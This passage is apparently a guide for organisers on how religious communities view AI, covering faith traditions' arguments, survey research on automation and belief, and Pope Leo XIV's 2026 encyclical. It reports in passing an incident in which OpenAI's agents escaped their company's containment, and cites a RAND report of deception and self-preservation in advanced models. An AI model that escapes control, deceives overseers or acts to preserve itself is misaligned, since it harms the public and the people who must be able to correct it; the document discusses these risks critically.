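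This objection applies mainly to systems built to hold attention or gratify every wish. Hershock grants that AI could help to eliminate hunger and give everyone access to healthcare, and a model that predicts crop disease does not feed cravings. He thinks technology should support intelligent human practices without supplanting them, and foster concentration instead of distraction. It should also promote freedom of attention and intention, and leave room for the effort of learning to appreciate others and contribute to their lives. In *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*, he calls the existential risks of superintelligence undeniable but hopes that people can turn them into opportunities.

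### The option to refuse

Chaudhary ends his essay by arguing that, for any future with AI to be good, individuals and communities must be able to refuse AI without suffering any disadvantage. In Islam, people owe their submission to God alone, and Chaudhary thinks that AI built into every service and institution could become an instrument of power for a few, or an idol to which everyone must submit.

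He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes and whose illusions helped keep a tyrant in power. He also warns that merely discussing a positive future with AI can imply that AI is inevitable. By his account, an organiser who opens a meeting with "How should we use AI?" has already taken a side.

Refusal "without any disadvantage" is a demanding standard. Suppose a hospital dismisses its radiologists because software reads scans more accurately. A patient who refuses the software has nobody to read her scan. The hospital could pay to keep a few radiologists, but her diagnosis might still be less reliable, and no policy could make up for that. Chaudhary might accept a guaranteed human alternative in essential services, though this is unclear from his essay.

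His condition allows voluntary tools but counts against compulsory AI in schools, workplaces and public offices. It counts most strongly against superintelligence, because nobody could opt out of the consequences if people lost control of it.

Other Muslim scholars focus more on guiding the technology. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) draws on fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, to develop a framework for responsible AI development and use. A Muslim could follow such a framework and still refuse particular systems.

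Catholic thinkers have raised a similar question about choice. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, says the central question of a book he co-wrote is whether humans will get to make choices in the future or AI will make them all. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Green (2024) adds that AI's designers must respect objective moral truths.

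### David Zvi Kalman's Jewish approach

David Zvi Kalman, a research fellow at the Shalom Hartman Institute, looks for places where religions disagree about AI. He argues that a faith that only opposes exploiting the weak will not stand out from everyone else who opposes it. *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say* (Kalman, 2024) contrasts his view of the image of God with that of the Southern Baptist Convention. According to Kalman, the Baptists reserve the image for biological humans, including embryos, and so deny personhood to every AI system, however humanlike. In a 2019 statement on AI, quoted in Public Square Magazine, their public policy agency also says that technology is incapable of moral agency.

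Kalman agrees that biological humans have infinite value. But he thinks their value is also tied to what we perceive as human, and that borderline beings can have degrees of personhood. Since some machines present themselves as people, he concludes that we should seriously consider granting them some level of personhood. He expects this to protect humans, because people who dismiss an ability as something a mere machine has may also think less of the humans who have it.

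Kalman himself raises the most serious objection. If humanlike behaviour confers value, people with disabilities that limit such behaviour might seem to have less value. He answers that biology and behaviour both count, which protects disabled people but leaves the weight of each unclear. A company might also train its product to act human so that it gains legal protection.

He thinks that making humanlike software has something in common with creating human life, and that developers should build and maintain it with extreme care, but he does not object to AI as such. He also finds it less dangerous to think of AI as humanity's child than as a god, though he admits that both ideas contain "notes of potential heresy". These issues would not arise with a program that only plays chess.

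Kalman (2026), in *14 mostly Jewish thoughts on the Pope's AI Encyclical*, welcomes Judaism's small size and decentralisation because they allow many little experiments in AI theology and policy. An essay from JNS, a Jewish news service, takes a more practical view, citing Rabbi Jacob J. Schachter's advice to embrace steel and make ploughshares instead of resisting it because it can make swords. The essay also favours banning smartphones in schools.

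### Religious arguments for hope

Many believers have hope for AI because they have a duty to relieve suffering, and so have reason to support AI if it can heal the sick or feed the hungry. Chinmay Pandya, a former psychiatrist who helps to lead the All World Gayatri Parivar, connects this hope with *seva*, the Hindu principle of selfless service. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2024), he looks forward to better healthcare, farming and education. Even a Buddhist critic of AI, writing in *Tricycle*, lists the accurate diagnosis of disease among the technology's extraordinary benefits.

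The duty to heal is a good reason to build medical AI but a weaker reason to build superintelligence. Anyone who uses it to justify superintelligence has to show that more limited systems could not produce the same cures and that the extra benefit is worth the extra danger.

Other believers see AI as a product of God-given human creativity. Dyer reads God's command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply" as covering houses, music, tools and machines as well as children. He also follows the Protestant reformers in treating every honest occupation as a calling. On this view, AI can be a good gift that people must look after. Isaiah's prophecy that people will beat their swords into ploughshares suggests to him that tools should be reshaped rather than abolished. But he also fears that AI could cut people off from their callings, which is close to Croft's worry about work.

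In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Walter Kim (2026) of the National Association of Evangelicals similarly sees great opportunities in AI but thinks that people must deliberately direct them towards human flourishing. The essay in The Standard argues that if a finite human mind can build such systems, people should marvel at the creator of that mind.

Catholics disagree sharply about how much to celebrate AI. On the AI Church Toolkit podcast, Sister Ilia Delio presented AI as part of the unfolding of creation, drawing on the evolutionary theology of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Scalia, by contrast, calls AI "simply humanity, presented in new packaging".

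Hindu writers also disagree about a future without work. In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, published in Hinduism Today, Katir (2026) imagines machines doing the daily work of 95% of people, which would give ordinary families time for the long meditation once possible mainly for renunciates. He considers this an enormous gain because he holds that the purpose of life is spiritual realisation. Pandya thinks the same change would rob people of their purpose. He also fears that AI will erode human agency, which Hindus need to grow spiritually and take responsibility for their own karma.

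Katir's own predictions partly support Pandya. He expects the most popular way of life to be AI-generated games and entertainment, and only one of three future "tribes" to turn to spiritual practice. Free time alone would therefore not bring about the future he hopes for.

Katir considers a catastrophe profoundly unlikely because he believes the gods guide human evolution, and he notes that humanity survived gunpowder and the nuclear bomb. That survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be alive to discuss the question if an earlier technology had killed everyone. But he also credits treaties and institutions with preventing nuclear disaster, so an organiser could ask him to support similar safeguards for AI without disputing his trust in the gods.

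The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows members to use AI for research, editing and translation in church assignments, but AI cannot replace the individual work and spiritual guidance that go into a talk, prayer or blessing. Church leaders should not rely on it to advise members on medical, financial or legal matters. Elder David A. Bednar, one of the church's apostles, taught that advances such as AI are part of God "hastening His work", but also warned students that there are "no spiritual shortcuts".

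Bednar said that AI can be good or bad depending on how people use it. Vijayesh Lal, general secretary of the Evangelical Fellowship of India, disagrees. He said at the webinar where Samuel spoke that tools are rarely neutral and AI is not neutral at all, according to Christian Daily International. If Lal is right, good intentions will not be enough, because a product's design pushes its users in some direction.

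The Latter-day Saint guidance covers today's tools, so it does not amount to approval of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Latter-day Saint scholars and leaders met in Salt Lake City in November 2025 to discuss the risks of AI. The speakers included another apostle, Gerrit W. Gong, who had said at Brigham Young University that August that AI "is not God and cannot be God".

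### Questions to ask in conversation

People seldom state their reasons as premises and a conclusion. Asking about a concrete case is more likely to reveal them, and a person may hold several of these views at once.

| Argument | Question | Reply that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | If a machine could do your job better than you, what would that change? | "People would be treated as worthless." |
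| Idolatry | When, if ever, should people take an AI system's word as final? | "Never. Only God deserves that trust." |
| Babel and overreach | Is there anything people should not build, even if they could build it safely? | "Yes, a mind greater than ours." |
| No soul or consciousness | If a machine said it was in pain, what should we do? | "Nothing. There is nobody in there." |
| Effort and limits | What would you refuse to hand over to a machine that did it better? | "Sitting with my mother when she is dying." |
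| Attention | If AI gave you whatever you wanted at once, how would you change? | "I would forget how to want anything else." |
| The option to refuse | What should happen to someone who wants nothing to do with AI? | "They should lose nothing by it." |
| Kalman's degrees of personhood | Could a machine act so much like a person that mistreating it would be wrong? | "Yes, though it would not be our equal." |
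| Healing | What, if anything, would you most like AI to do? | "Cure the disease that killed my brother." |
| Creativity as a gift | Is building AI a good or a bad use of human talent? | "Good. God made us to make things." |
| Welfare and spiritual growth | If you no longer had to work, how would you spend your days? | "In service and meditation." |
| AI as a tool | Which tasks in your congregation would you give to AI, and which would you keep? | "It can translate the talk, but I must write it." |

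## Identifying the objection: distrust of the makers and of the forecasts

Ruth distrusts AI companies, and Esther doesn't believe the forecasts. These doubts rest more on experience and evidence than on doctrine, so either woman might change her mind if companies behaved differently or better evidence appeared.

Ruth already believes in benefits such as cures and cheaper care, but speakers often answer people like her by listing them. A longer list shows her more that she could miss out on if the company keeps the benefits for the rich, and it makes the speaker sound like a salesman. He would do better to answer her questions about inspection, liability and prices.

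### Social media and commercial incentives

Many religious leaders judge AI companies by what social media companies did. Some told Higgins, for his column in Mint, that the technology industry had failed to keep social media from becoming harmful. Chris Goswami, who founded a group that writes AI guidelines for churches, says in Christian Today's *We don't want to lose the Holy Spirit* that people understood the effects of social media only much later. He wants churches to think about AI now rather than in hindsight.

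This is an argument by analogy with social media companies, which earned more when people stayed longer and so had a reason to show them whatever kept them there. A company whose chatbot flatters lonely people could profit in the same way. The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith-based organisations in asking lawmakers to ensure that algorithms do not reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns".

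The analogy is imperfect because a company that sells subscriptions or serves businesses gains much less from each extra hour of use. Ruth could reply that companies can change how they make money. An organiser will probably do better to discuss rules that would work whatever a company's motives, such as legal liability for harm.

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents strengthens Ruth's doubt because a leading company failed to contain its own system. The heads of several AI companies have since endorsed a slowdown, which counts somewhat against the view that they care only about speed. Ruth still has good reason to trust a rule that someone else enforces more than a promise.

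### Concentrated power and lost work

Some believers would worry about AI companies even if the companies behaved well, because they think nobody should have so much power. In *God, Humanity and AI*, an essay on a Seventh-day Adventist website, Jones (2025) fears that large populations could come to depend on a few corporations. He quotes the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong, who said that "power concentrated in the hands of a relative few challenges the common good".

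Some believers fear governments more than companies, so the usual reply that competitors and governments can restrain any one company may not reassure them. Christianity Today's *Artificial Intelligence Favors the Powerful. But It Doesn't Have To*, published with the 2019 evangelical statement on AI, cites China's use of AI against minority groups as an example. People with this fear will want limits on how governments use AI as well as on what companies sell. Spreading powerful AI more widely would reduce the concentration of power, but it would also give the technology to more people who might misuse it.

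AI companies' calls for a slowdown do not settle whether the companies can be trusted, because a slowdown could protect the public but could also help today's leading companies stay ahead.

Clergy worry about job loss partly because they will have to look after the people affected. Goswami thinks this may be the biggest pastoral task churches face over the next two to five years, and he doubts pastors are equipped for it. According to WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, Bishop Cantú told fellow bishops that their task force would monitor AI's effects on labour and advocate for workers. The bishops also updated their investment guidelines and will encourage companies to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. As investors, they have some leverage that a single congregation lacks.

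Goswami himself offers the best reply to fears that work will disappear. The industrial revolution destroyed many jobs but eventually created more, and he expects the same from AI. This is little comfort to a 55-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job this year. The reply would also be weaker if AGI arrived, because a system able to do most intellectual work could do many of the new jobs too.

Fear of mass unemployment can depend on a forecast that other members of the congregation reject. Jones cites Dario Amodei's talk of a "white-collar bloodbath", but this is evidence of what one chief executive expects, not of what has happened to workers. An organiser could ask whether people have already seen jobs disappear or are worried about future losses.

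### Who gets to decide

Jones also argues that the pursuit of AGI is rooted in "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". He mainly means transhumanism, the view that human nature has no special status and that people should use technology to improve on it. He quotes the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who said, "We will create God in our own image", and mentions that the computer scientist Richard Sutton is open to a "successor species" replacing humanity. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, the introduction to a Religion News Service podcast, Woodward (2026) describes Silicon Valley's talk of salvation and extinction as "a theology of sorts". Believers who see this talk as a rival religion may distrust the industry's warnings as much as its promises.

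A few striking remarks by famous men do not show what most AI engineers believe, and engineers with unusual beliefs might still build safe products. But believers can object that a small group is making decisions for everyone without asking them, which would be a fair complaint even if the group were devout.

The best reply to distrust of AI companies is to give more people a say. Waleed Kadous, who developed a chatbot for Muslims, thinks secular humanism has influenced these companies far more than religion has. According to an Economist article in Mint, he has still attended Anthropic's meetings with people of several faiths, and the employee who chairs them takes the feedback to the company's leaders. These meetings weaken the complaint that nobody in the industry listens, but the complaint about who decides remains, because the guests cannot overrule the company.

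### Chatbots in place of clergy and community

The Economist article suggests that religious leaders' biggest worry may be that people are taking their questions to AI instead of to spiritual authorities. Kadous fears that chatbots will make religious practice more individual, because they focus on the user rather than the user's community. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun, worries that people who get used to artificial comfort will cope less well with suffering and with other people's flaws. Tests in which chatbots seldom mentioned religion have added to such fears.

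Daniel Copeland, who runs research at Barna, warns in The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) that thousands of pastors relying on the same AI tools could all arrive at the same quick, easy answers.

The Believe Journal's *AI and the Church* cites a Barna finding that nearly one in three American adults would trust spiritual advice from AI as much as advice from a pastor. That figure may overstate trust in AI, since someone who trusts neither could also say yes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari went further at Davos in January 2026, predicting that AI would take over religions built from words, according to The Western Journal's *Christians Must Show Why AI Code Can Never Replace God's Creation*. He asked what happens to a religion of the book when the greatest expert on the book is an AI. Part of the answer is that religious communities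 do much more than interpret texts. Their members also sit with mourners and bring them meals, which a chatbot could not do even if it knew the Talmud better than any rabbi.

AI may give clergy more time for such work. Christopher Benek, a pastor in Miami, told The Economist that he uses it to speed up administration and research, leaving him more time to study and meet people. The printing press also weakened the clergy's control over how Christians read the Bible, but Christianity survived. People who ask chatbots for moral advice may be adding a source instead of replacing one, since Zheng and colleagues found that the more religious people were, the more guidance they sought from all kinds of sources.

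### Does automation weaken religion?

The main evidence that automation might contribute to religious decline comes from Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. They start from the idea that people turn to religion partly for practical help, as when they pray for a cure. If machines seem able to solve such problems, people may feel less need for God. The researchers tested this with one experiment and four studies that followed groups over time.

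The first study covered 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. The researchers compared the number of industrial robots in each country with Gallup polls in which more than two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. Religiosity fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above the average) and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for wealth, population, access to phones and electricity, and attitudes to having children. They also compared 110 American metropolitan areas and found a similar decline where the number of robots had grown fastest.

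The third study used surveys of 69,021 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2020. The researchers had no direct measure of exposure to AI, so they used the importance of programming in each person's occupation. They reported that the odds of believing in God were 45% lower for people one standard deviation above the average on this measure. They described these people as 45% less likely to believe, a figure that Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* repeats, but this wording makes the difference sound larger than it is. For someone with a 50% chance of believing in God, cutting the odds by 45% leaves a chance of about 35%.

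Even that figure compares different people, and those who choose programming may have been less religious to begin with. The researchers also looked at how individuals changed over time, using 5,542 people who had answered at least six surveys. In this comparison, the odds of belief fell by only about 2% for each extra unit of exposure, which would move a 50% chance to about 49.5%.

The last two studies looked at AI more directly. One followed 238 mostly Muslim employees for three weeks at an Indonesian factory that was adopting AI. Those who worked more with it later reported lower religiosity, even after the researchers adjusted for how religious they had been at the start. The other was an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction. But participants had to judge for themselves how each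 advance affected their faith, and they may not have known. Researchers have also struggled to replicate the results of earlier experiments in which a brief prompt seemed to weaken religious belief.

Another weakness of the largest studies is that they use industrial robots, which are an odd way to test Jackson and colleagues' theory. The researchers think AI threatens religion because it seems to have almost supernatural powers, and they expect factory assembly lines to impress people less. Countries and cities that install many robots may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

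Recent American data weigh against any rapid decline. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025) found that prayer, attendance and the importance of religion had held fairly steady since 2020, while chatbots spread widely. The National Catholic Reporter gives the latest figures as 46% of Americans praying daily and 34% attending services at least once a month. These results do not refute Jackson and colleagues, because a decline of 3% per decade would be about 1.5% in five years, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in polls.

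An organiser could fairly tell a worried pastor that automation may slightly weaken religion, but that nobody has shown chatbots are emptying churches. Jackson and colleagues themselves think religion might endure as a source of moral guidance, because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions.

### Doubts about extinction and superintelligence

When someone like Esther distrusts a forecast, it is better to ask which step in the argument behind it she finds hard to believe. She may doubt that AI will soon match human abilities. Or she may accept that but doubt that people would lose control of it, or that everyone would die if they did. People who want to persuade her often offer a more frightening forecast instead. If she distrusts an estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, an estimate of 50% will not help, because it gives her no new evidence.

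The Christians who spoke to Evangelicals Now in September 2026 had different reasons for doubt. Merrifield may be right to be cynical about the companies' motives, but a self-serving warning can still be true. The best reply is his own point that people outside the companies had been urging caution for years. An organiser could give him their arguments without citing the chief executives. The July attack also weakens the idea that the warnings are only marketing, because it did not depend on anyone's prediction.

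Wyatt doubted that AI would cause human extinction, but not that it could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. He was especially concerned about malicious people using AI agents. According to Evangelicals Now, Amodei similarly warns in his essay of a swarm of agents that takes over the internet and causes a financial catastrophe. The two men could therefore support many of the same precautions without agreeing about extinction. The July attack supports Wyatt's concern about computer systems, though it also suggests that the danger does not always require a malicious human, and it provides much less evidence about extinction.

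Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth. The campaigners who want to ban it agree with him in one sense, because they would have no reason to seek a ban if nobody could prevent it. But superintelligence could still be possible even if it isn't inevitable. Watts also argued that it could replace humanity only by means of robots, which need electricity, whereas people have lived without electricity for millennia. But most people alive today depend on electricity for food, water and medicine, so a system that disrupted the supply could do enormous harm without robots. Watts himself thinks that rival superintelligent factions would probably try to destroy each other, which would endanger the people around them.

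An organiser can discuss safety with Watts without disputing his deeper objection, which is to materialism. The July attack makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but it cannot show that superintelligence is coming.

Jones takes loss of control much more seriously. He thinks AI companies are trying to build systems that are more intelligent than people and can act on their own. He cites a report from RAND, an American research organisation, that found warning signs in advanced models, including deception and self-preservation. He also expects people to hand over control gradually, even if AI never makes a sudden leap. On this view, the danger could grow through many decisions that each seem convenient.

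The July attack fits Jones's warning well, but he goes further than his evidence when he says superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable by nature. The RAND report makes the weaker claim that certain abilities could help models evade oversight. Jones also draws on work from the Future of Life Institute, so his essay does not independently confirm that organisation's fears from a religious standpoint. It does show that a writer can put those fears in terms a religious audience will recognise.

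People can act without settling this argument. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that Walter Kim and other Christian and Jewish leaders signed a declaration to that effect in October 2025. Wyatt could support the declaration as readily as Jones could.

### The end times and God's providence

Many Christians and Muslims believe God will bring history to an end, and some see AI as a sign that the end is near. Joseph Hutchinson told his congregation in Orangeburg how useful AI surveillance would be to the powers described in Revelation. He is ready for the rapture, when he expects Christ to take believers to heaven before a time of great suffering. He told Higgins that the future "doesn't scare me, but it bothers me for the other people that aren't ready".

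Hutchinson's beliefs have given him the urgent task of preparing people to meet God, but that task doesn't require AI regulation. He seems to oppose a slowdown because he is concerned about China, not because of Revelation, and he still hopes for cures.

An organiser would therefore gain little by arguing with Hutchinson about Revelation. More alarming forecasts might not help either. Hutchinson said when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right, so his listeners could come away with a stronger faith and no interest in AI safety. But he worries that people could misuse AI's power, so an organiser could ask whether he would support limits on surveillance, or security tests that did not hold the country back.

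Jones also invokes prophecy but reaches a different conclusion. He warns that persuasive AI systems could lead people astray, much like the figures of apocalyptic prophecy, and asks for licensing, safety standards and liability.

Psychologists have found a similar division in surveys. Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from five Christian, Jewish and Muslim groups and a nonreligious group (*End of world beliefs are common*). About a third believed that the world would end in their lifetime. Each participant then considered one of five kinds of global risk, one of which was technological risk, including unregulated AI (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

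People who thought the world would end soon saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought God or another supernatural force would cause the end were less willing to support such action, and evangelicals and Muslims scored highly on this belief. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet concluded that people who expect the world to end soon still care deeply about the future.

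These results may not fully apply to AI policy. Only about a fifth of the participants considered technological risks. The extreme actions included martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget. Someone could reject both and still want safety tests. The study also cannot show that beliefs about the end of the world cause people's views on policy.

Belief in providence, God's care for the world and guidance of its history, can also lead people either to do nothing, because they trust that God would never let a machine destroy humanity, or to act, because they think God expects them to help. Noah Manyika takes the second view in The Christian Post's *Is our faith safe in the age of artificial intelligence?*, saying that God calls his people to shape the future and not to fear it. He describes Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as a form of providence for many people.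 On that view, God may protect people through the defences they build.

This suggests that the best reply to resignation is to appeal to what believers already do. People who trust God still lock their doors and take sick children to hospital. In a well-known saying, Muhammad tells a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. A Christian who is certain that humanity will survive until Christ returns can also remember that God has not prevented every war or famine. Her belief may rule out extinction, but it does not assure her that AI will not harm millions of people.

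Recent events cannot settle what God intends, because a believer could see the July attack as a sign of the end, or its limited damage as a sign of God's protection. An organiser can leave that question to the community and ask what its members think they should do in the meantime.

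## Reading official teaching first: the papal encyclical of May 2026

An organiser who hopes to work with Catholics on AI should read Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* before meeting them. Catholics who know it will soon notice if the organiser misstates his views or asks them to support something he has argued against. It would also help to read a Baptist resolution before meeting Baptists, or a fatwa before meeting Muslims, though an encyclical is longer and carries more weight with its community.

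Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Vatican published it ten days later. It has five chapters and a conclusion, about 42,300 words by the New York Times's count. Its paragraphs are numbered, so readers can cite them in any edition. The Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Promoting Integral Human Development offers a short guide to the argument, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. An organiser could start with the guide, then check any passage in the full text before quoting it.

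Exact wording needs extra care because this is the first encyclical the Vatican has published without an official Latin version. It came out in eight languages, including Arabic and Polish. If a discussion depends on one word, a second translation is worth checking.

Catholics don't give every sentence in a Church document the same weight. In their 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, the American bishops said that universal moral principles bind Catholics, but that people of good will may disagree with the bishops' judgements about particular policies. A reader can mark up *Magnifica Humanitas* in a similar way, noting where Leo teaches a principle, where he asks someone to act, and where Catholics still have to make up their own minds.

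### From Rerum Novarum to the Vatican's AI commission

Leo XIV signed his encyclical exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of workers in the new industrial economies. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism. He also taught that wages must be enough to live on, even if a desperate worker would accept less. He supported workers' associations and laws to protect the poor. Leo XIV took his name partly because of that letter. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

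Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical helps to explain what sort of document *Magnifica Humanitas* is. Leo set moral conditions on how owners could run their factories, without calling for the factories to close, and left unions and parliaments to work out the details. Catholics who think of AI as a second industrial revolution will therefore tend to look for regulation and protection for workers. The comparison is less helpful for thinking about loss of control over AI, since the machines of 1891 could not resist being switched off.

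Two Vatican dicasteries issued the note *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025, between the two encyclicals, with Pope Francis's approval. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence and warns against treating it as an artificial form of that intelligence. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, an essay on ecumenism.net, the note also covers education, health care, labour, social relations and war. It warns against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and calls for several levels of society to share decisions about regulation.

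The essay argues that the encyclical's main advance over *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two Vatican departments, is its broader scope and its authority as the pope's own social teaching. Someone preparing to talk to a bishop could cite the encyclical for the principle and turn to *Antiqua et Nova* for more detail on a subject such as health care.

Leo also approved a Vatican commission on AI at the start of May 2026. It brings together the dicasteries for human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication, along with the pontifical academies for life, sciences and social sciences. Its job is to help them work together and share information about their AI projects, including policies on using AI within the Holy See. Its described role does not include regulating AI or negotiating with AI companies, so a campaigner who wants Catholic support for a particular bill would do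 better to approach the bishops of the relevant country.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people build a tower to make a name for themselves. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah leads the returned exiles in rebuilding the ruined city. The dicastery explains the contrast as a choice about whether to let technology and progress alone guide civilisation or to make them serve the dignity of the person.

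The people of Jerusalem in Leo's second image are also builders, which makes it hard to read Babel as a warning against building at all, as preachers often do. His comparison is about who the work is for and whether the people affected have a part in it. A Catholic could use it to criticise a company that answers to nobody, or equally to support engineers who design a tool with the nurses who will use it.

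This fits Leo's view of technology in general. He values technological development as an expression of human creativity and doesn't think it evil. But he denies that it is ever neutral, a view close to that of Vijayesh Lal of the Evangelical Fellowship of India. People should therefore ask what a system was built to do, who profits from it and what habits it encourages. The dicastery adds that Leo mainly fears technology will become the absolute criterion of judgement, so that people accept whatever works best by technical standards.

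### Human dignity and paragraph 99

The second chapter sets out the principles of Catholic social teaching. Leo starts from the belief that human beings are made in the image of God, and derives from it inviolable rights and an intrinsic dignity that all human beings have "without distinctions", whatever their abilities.

In paragraph 99 Leo denies that AI has experience or a conscience. Some philosophers and AI researchers dispute the claim about experience, but much of what he bases on the paragraph can hold while that question remains open. The dicastery concludes from it that AI "cannot and should not assume a role of responsibility and supremacy over human intelligence". Suppose a hospital's software wrongly sends a patient home and she dies. The software can't apologise, answer to her family or accept punishment, so some person has to be responsible for the decision. Someone who is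 unsure what the software experiences could still accept that conclusion.

Paragraph 99 is compatible with AI being very capable, though readers can easily take it to deny this. A system could lack a conscience and still plan better than any general. If AI could never gain supremacy over people in practice, there would be little point in adding that it *should* not.

Leo also opposes transhumanism, which aims to overcome human limits through technology. His strongest reason, given in the final chapter, is theological. Christians believe that God became a human being with a body that could suffer and die, and Leo concludes from this that human greatness lies in freedom, love and grace rather than technical power. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't believe in the Incarnation. Even Catholics who accept it still have to decide which enhancements are medicine and which express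 contempt for being human, since spectacles and vaccines also overcome human limits.

### Work, truth and freedom

Leo considers work, truth and freedom in the fourth chapter. Like the Anglican bishop Steven Croft, he thinks work is part of how people find purpose and fulfilment, and he warns that it loses its human value when efficiency becomes the main standard. But Catholic teaching defines work broadly. In his 1981 encyclical on the subject, John Paul II included any activity, manual or intellectual, that people recognise as work. A Catholic could therefore accept a future with fewer paid jobs if people still had worthwhile things to do, such as looking after their parents, and enough money to live on.

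Leo criticises political deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. His remedy includes teaching people to tell truth from falsehood. That would help a voter who sees a suspicious video, but fabrications may become too good for even a well-taught person to spot. Education alone would then not solve the problem, and rules on labelling or liability might also be needed.

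Leo worries about freedom because people are becoming dependent on digital services that collect enormous amounts of data about them. The dicastery lists fair rules, shared responsibility and education as the defence. Rules and shared responsibility matter because a teenager can't reasonably be expected to resist, by willpower alone, a product that a team of engineers designed to hold her attention.

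### Who should have power over AI

Several of the principles in the second chapter are relevant to who controls AI. One is the universal destination of goods, the teaching that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone. Catholics accept private property but think owners have a duty to use it in ways that benefit others. If we apply this to Ruth's fear about the dementia cure, a company could own the patent but could not rightly set a price that shut out most patients. Ruth could use the principle to object to such a price, but she couldn't work out from it what the price should be.

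Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them. A school can decide whether pupils may use a chatbot for homework. No school or town can restrain an AI system that operates in fifty countries, so the principle also supports national laws and treaties. Catholics who fear big government and those who want international regulation can both appeal to subsidiarity, and they will have to argue about which level can handle a particular decision.

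### Weapons, war and "disarming" AI

In the fifth chapter, which is about war, Leo argues that giving people less control over weapons makes wars easier to start, and he opposes an AI arms race. The dicastery reports his concern that automation will make life-and-death decisions impersonal, when they ought to involve moral responsibility.

Leo goes further and calls just war theory "outdated". This Catholic tradition sets conditions that a war must meet to be morally permissible, and Leo says people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. Catholic soldiers and defence officials may well object, because the Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching, lists strict conditions for legitimate military defence. Someone organising a meeting on autonomous weapons could avoid that dispute by asking which decisions a human must make in any war.

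News reports of the encyclical often led with Leo's call to "disarm" AI. The most natural reading is that people should stop using AI to dominate one another, whether through military rivalry, manipulation or the pursuit of power. Someone who read only the headlines might think that he wanted to abolish the technology or was speaking only about weapons. But he values technology as a product of human creativity, and he asks believers to begin by disarming their words. Read this way, his call would rule out some uses of AI and some reasons for building it, but would not by itself require a company to stop training a model.

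### What Leo asks people to do

Leo's requests depend more on circumstances than his principles do, and they leave practical questions on which two faithful Catholics could disagree.

| Group | What Leo asks for | What an organiser would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Regulation of AI, no arms race, and human moral responsibility for decisions about life and death | Which systems to regulate, who inspects them, and how much human control over a weapon is enough |
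| Companies | Technology that serves human dignity, and a share of the responsibility for protecting people's freedom | Who pays for harm, and what a company owes workers whose jobs it automates |
| Believers | Justice, attention to victims, dialogue, prayer and care for the weakest | Which bills to support, and which AI tools to use |

Leo doesn't expect ordinary people to solve all this. In paragraph 213 he quotes the Catholic novelist J. R. R. Tolkien, whose wizard Gandalf says that "it is not our part to master all the tides of the world" and that people should do what they can in their own time, so that those who live later have clean earth to till. An organiser with a small budget may find this passage more useful than the chapters on states and armies. For example, a parish can ask its local hospital who is responsible when software makes a mistake, even if it can't influence a treaty.

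### Superintelligence, loss of control and a halt

People who campaign about the most extreme risks need to be especially careful with this encyclical, because the dicastery's summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its closest statement is that AI should not have supremacy over human intelligence. That gives Catholics a reason to oppose a system that would rule over people, but it isn't a prediction that anyone will build one.

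Reuters reported Leo's warning that some weapons are now beyond human control. This concern is narrower than the fear that a general-purpose AI system could resist correction. A commander may lose control of a weapon simply because it acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

Reuters also reported that Leo urged the world to slow AI down, but the summary contains no call for a halt or a permanent ban. A campaigner could fairly tell a bishop that the pope wants slower and better-regulated development. Saying that he wants to ban superintelligence would go beyond these accounts, and might lead the bishop to doubt the campaigner's other claims.

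She could make better use of *Antiqua et Nova*, which mentions both AGI and superintelligence as things that some researchers hope for and others fear. It also reports that some AI researchers see a risk to humanity's survival, and says this danger deserves serious attention. But it treats the possibility as hypothetical and does not estimate how likely it is.

Leo wrote the encyclical before the July attack by OpenAI's agents and the September calls for a slowdown. Catholics may now apply his principles more strictly than they would have in May. An organiser can encourage them to do so, provided she presents any stricter conclusions as theirs and not as the pope's teaching.

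### How people received the encyclical

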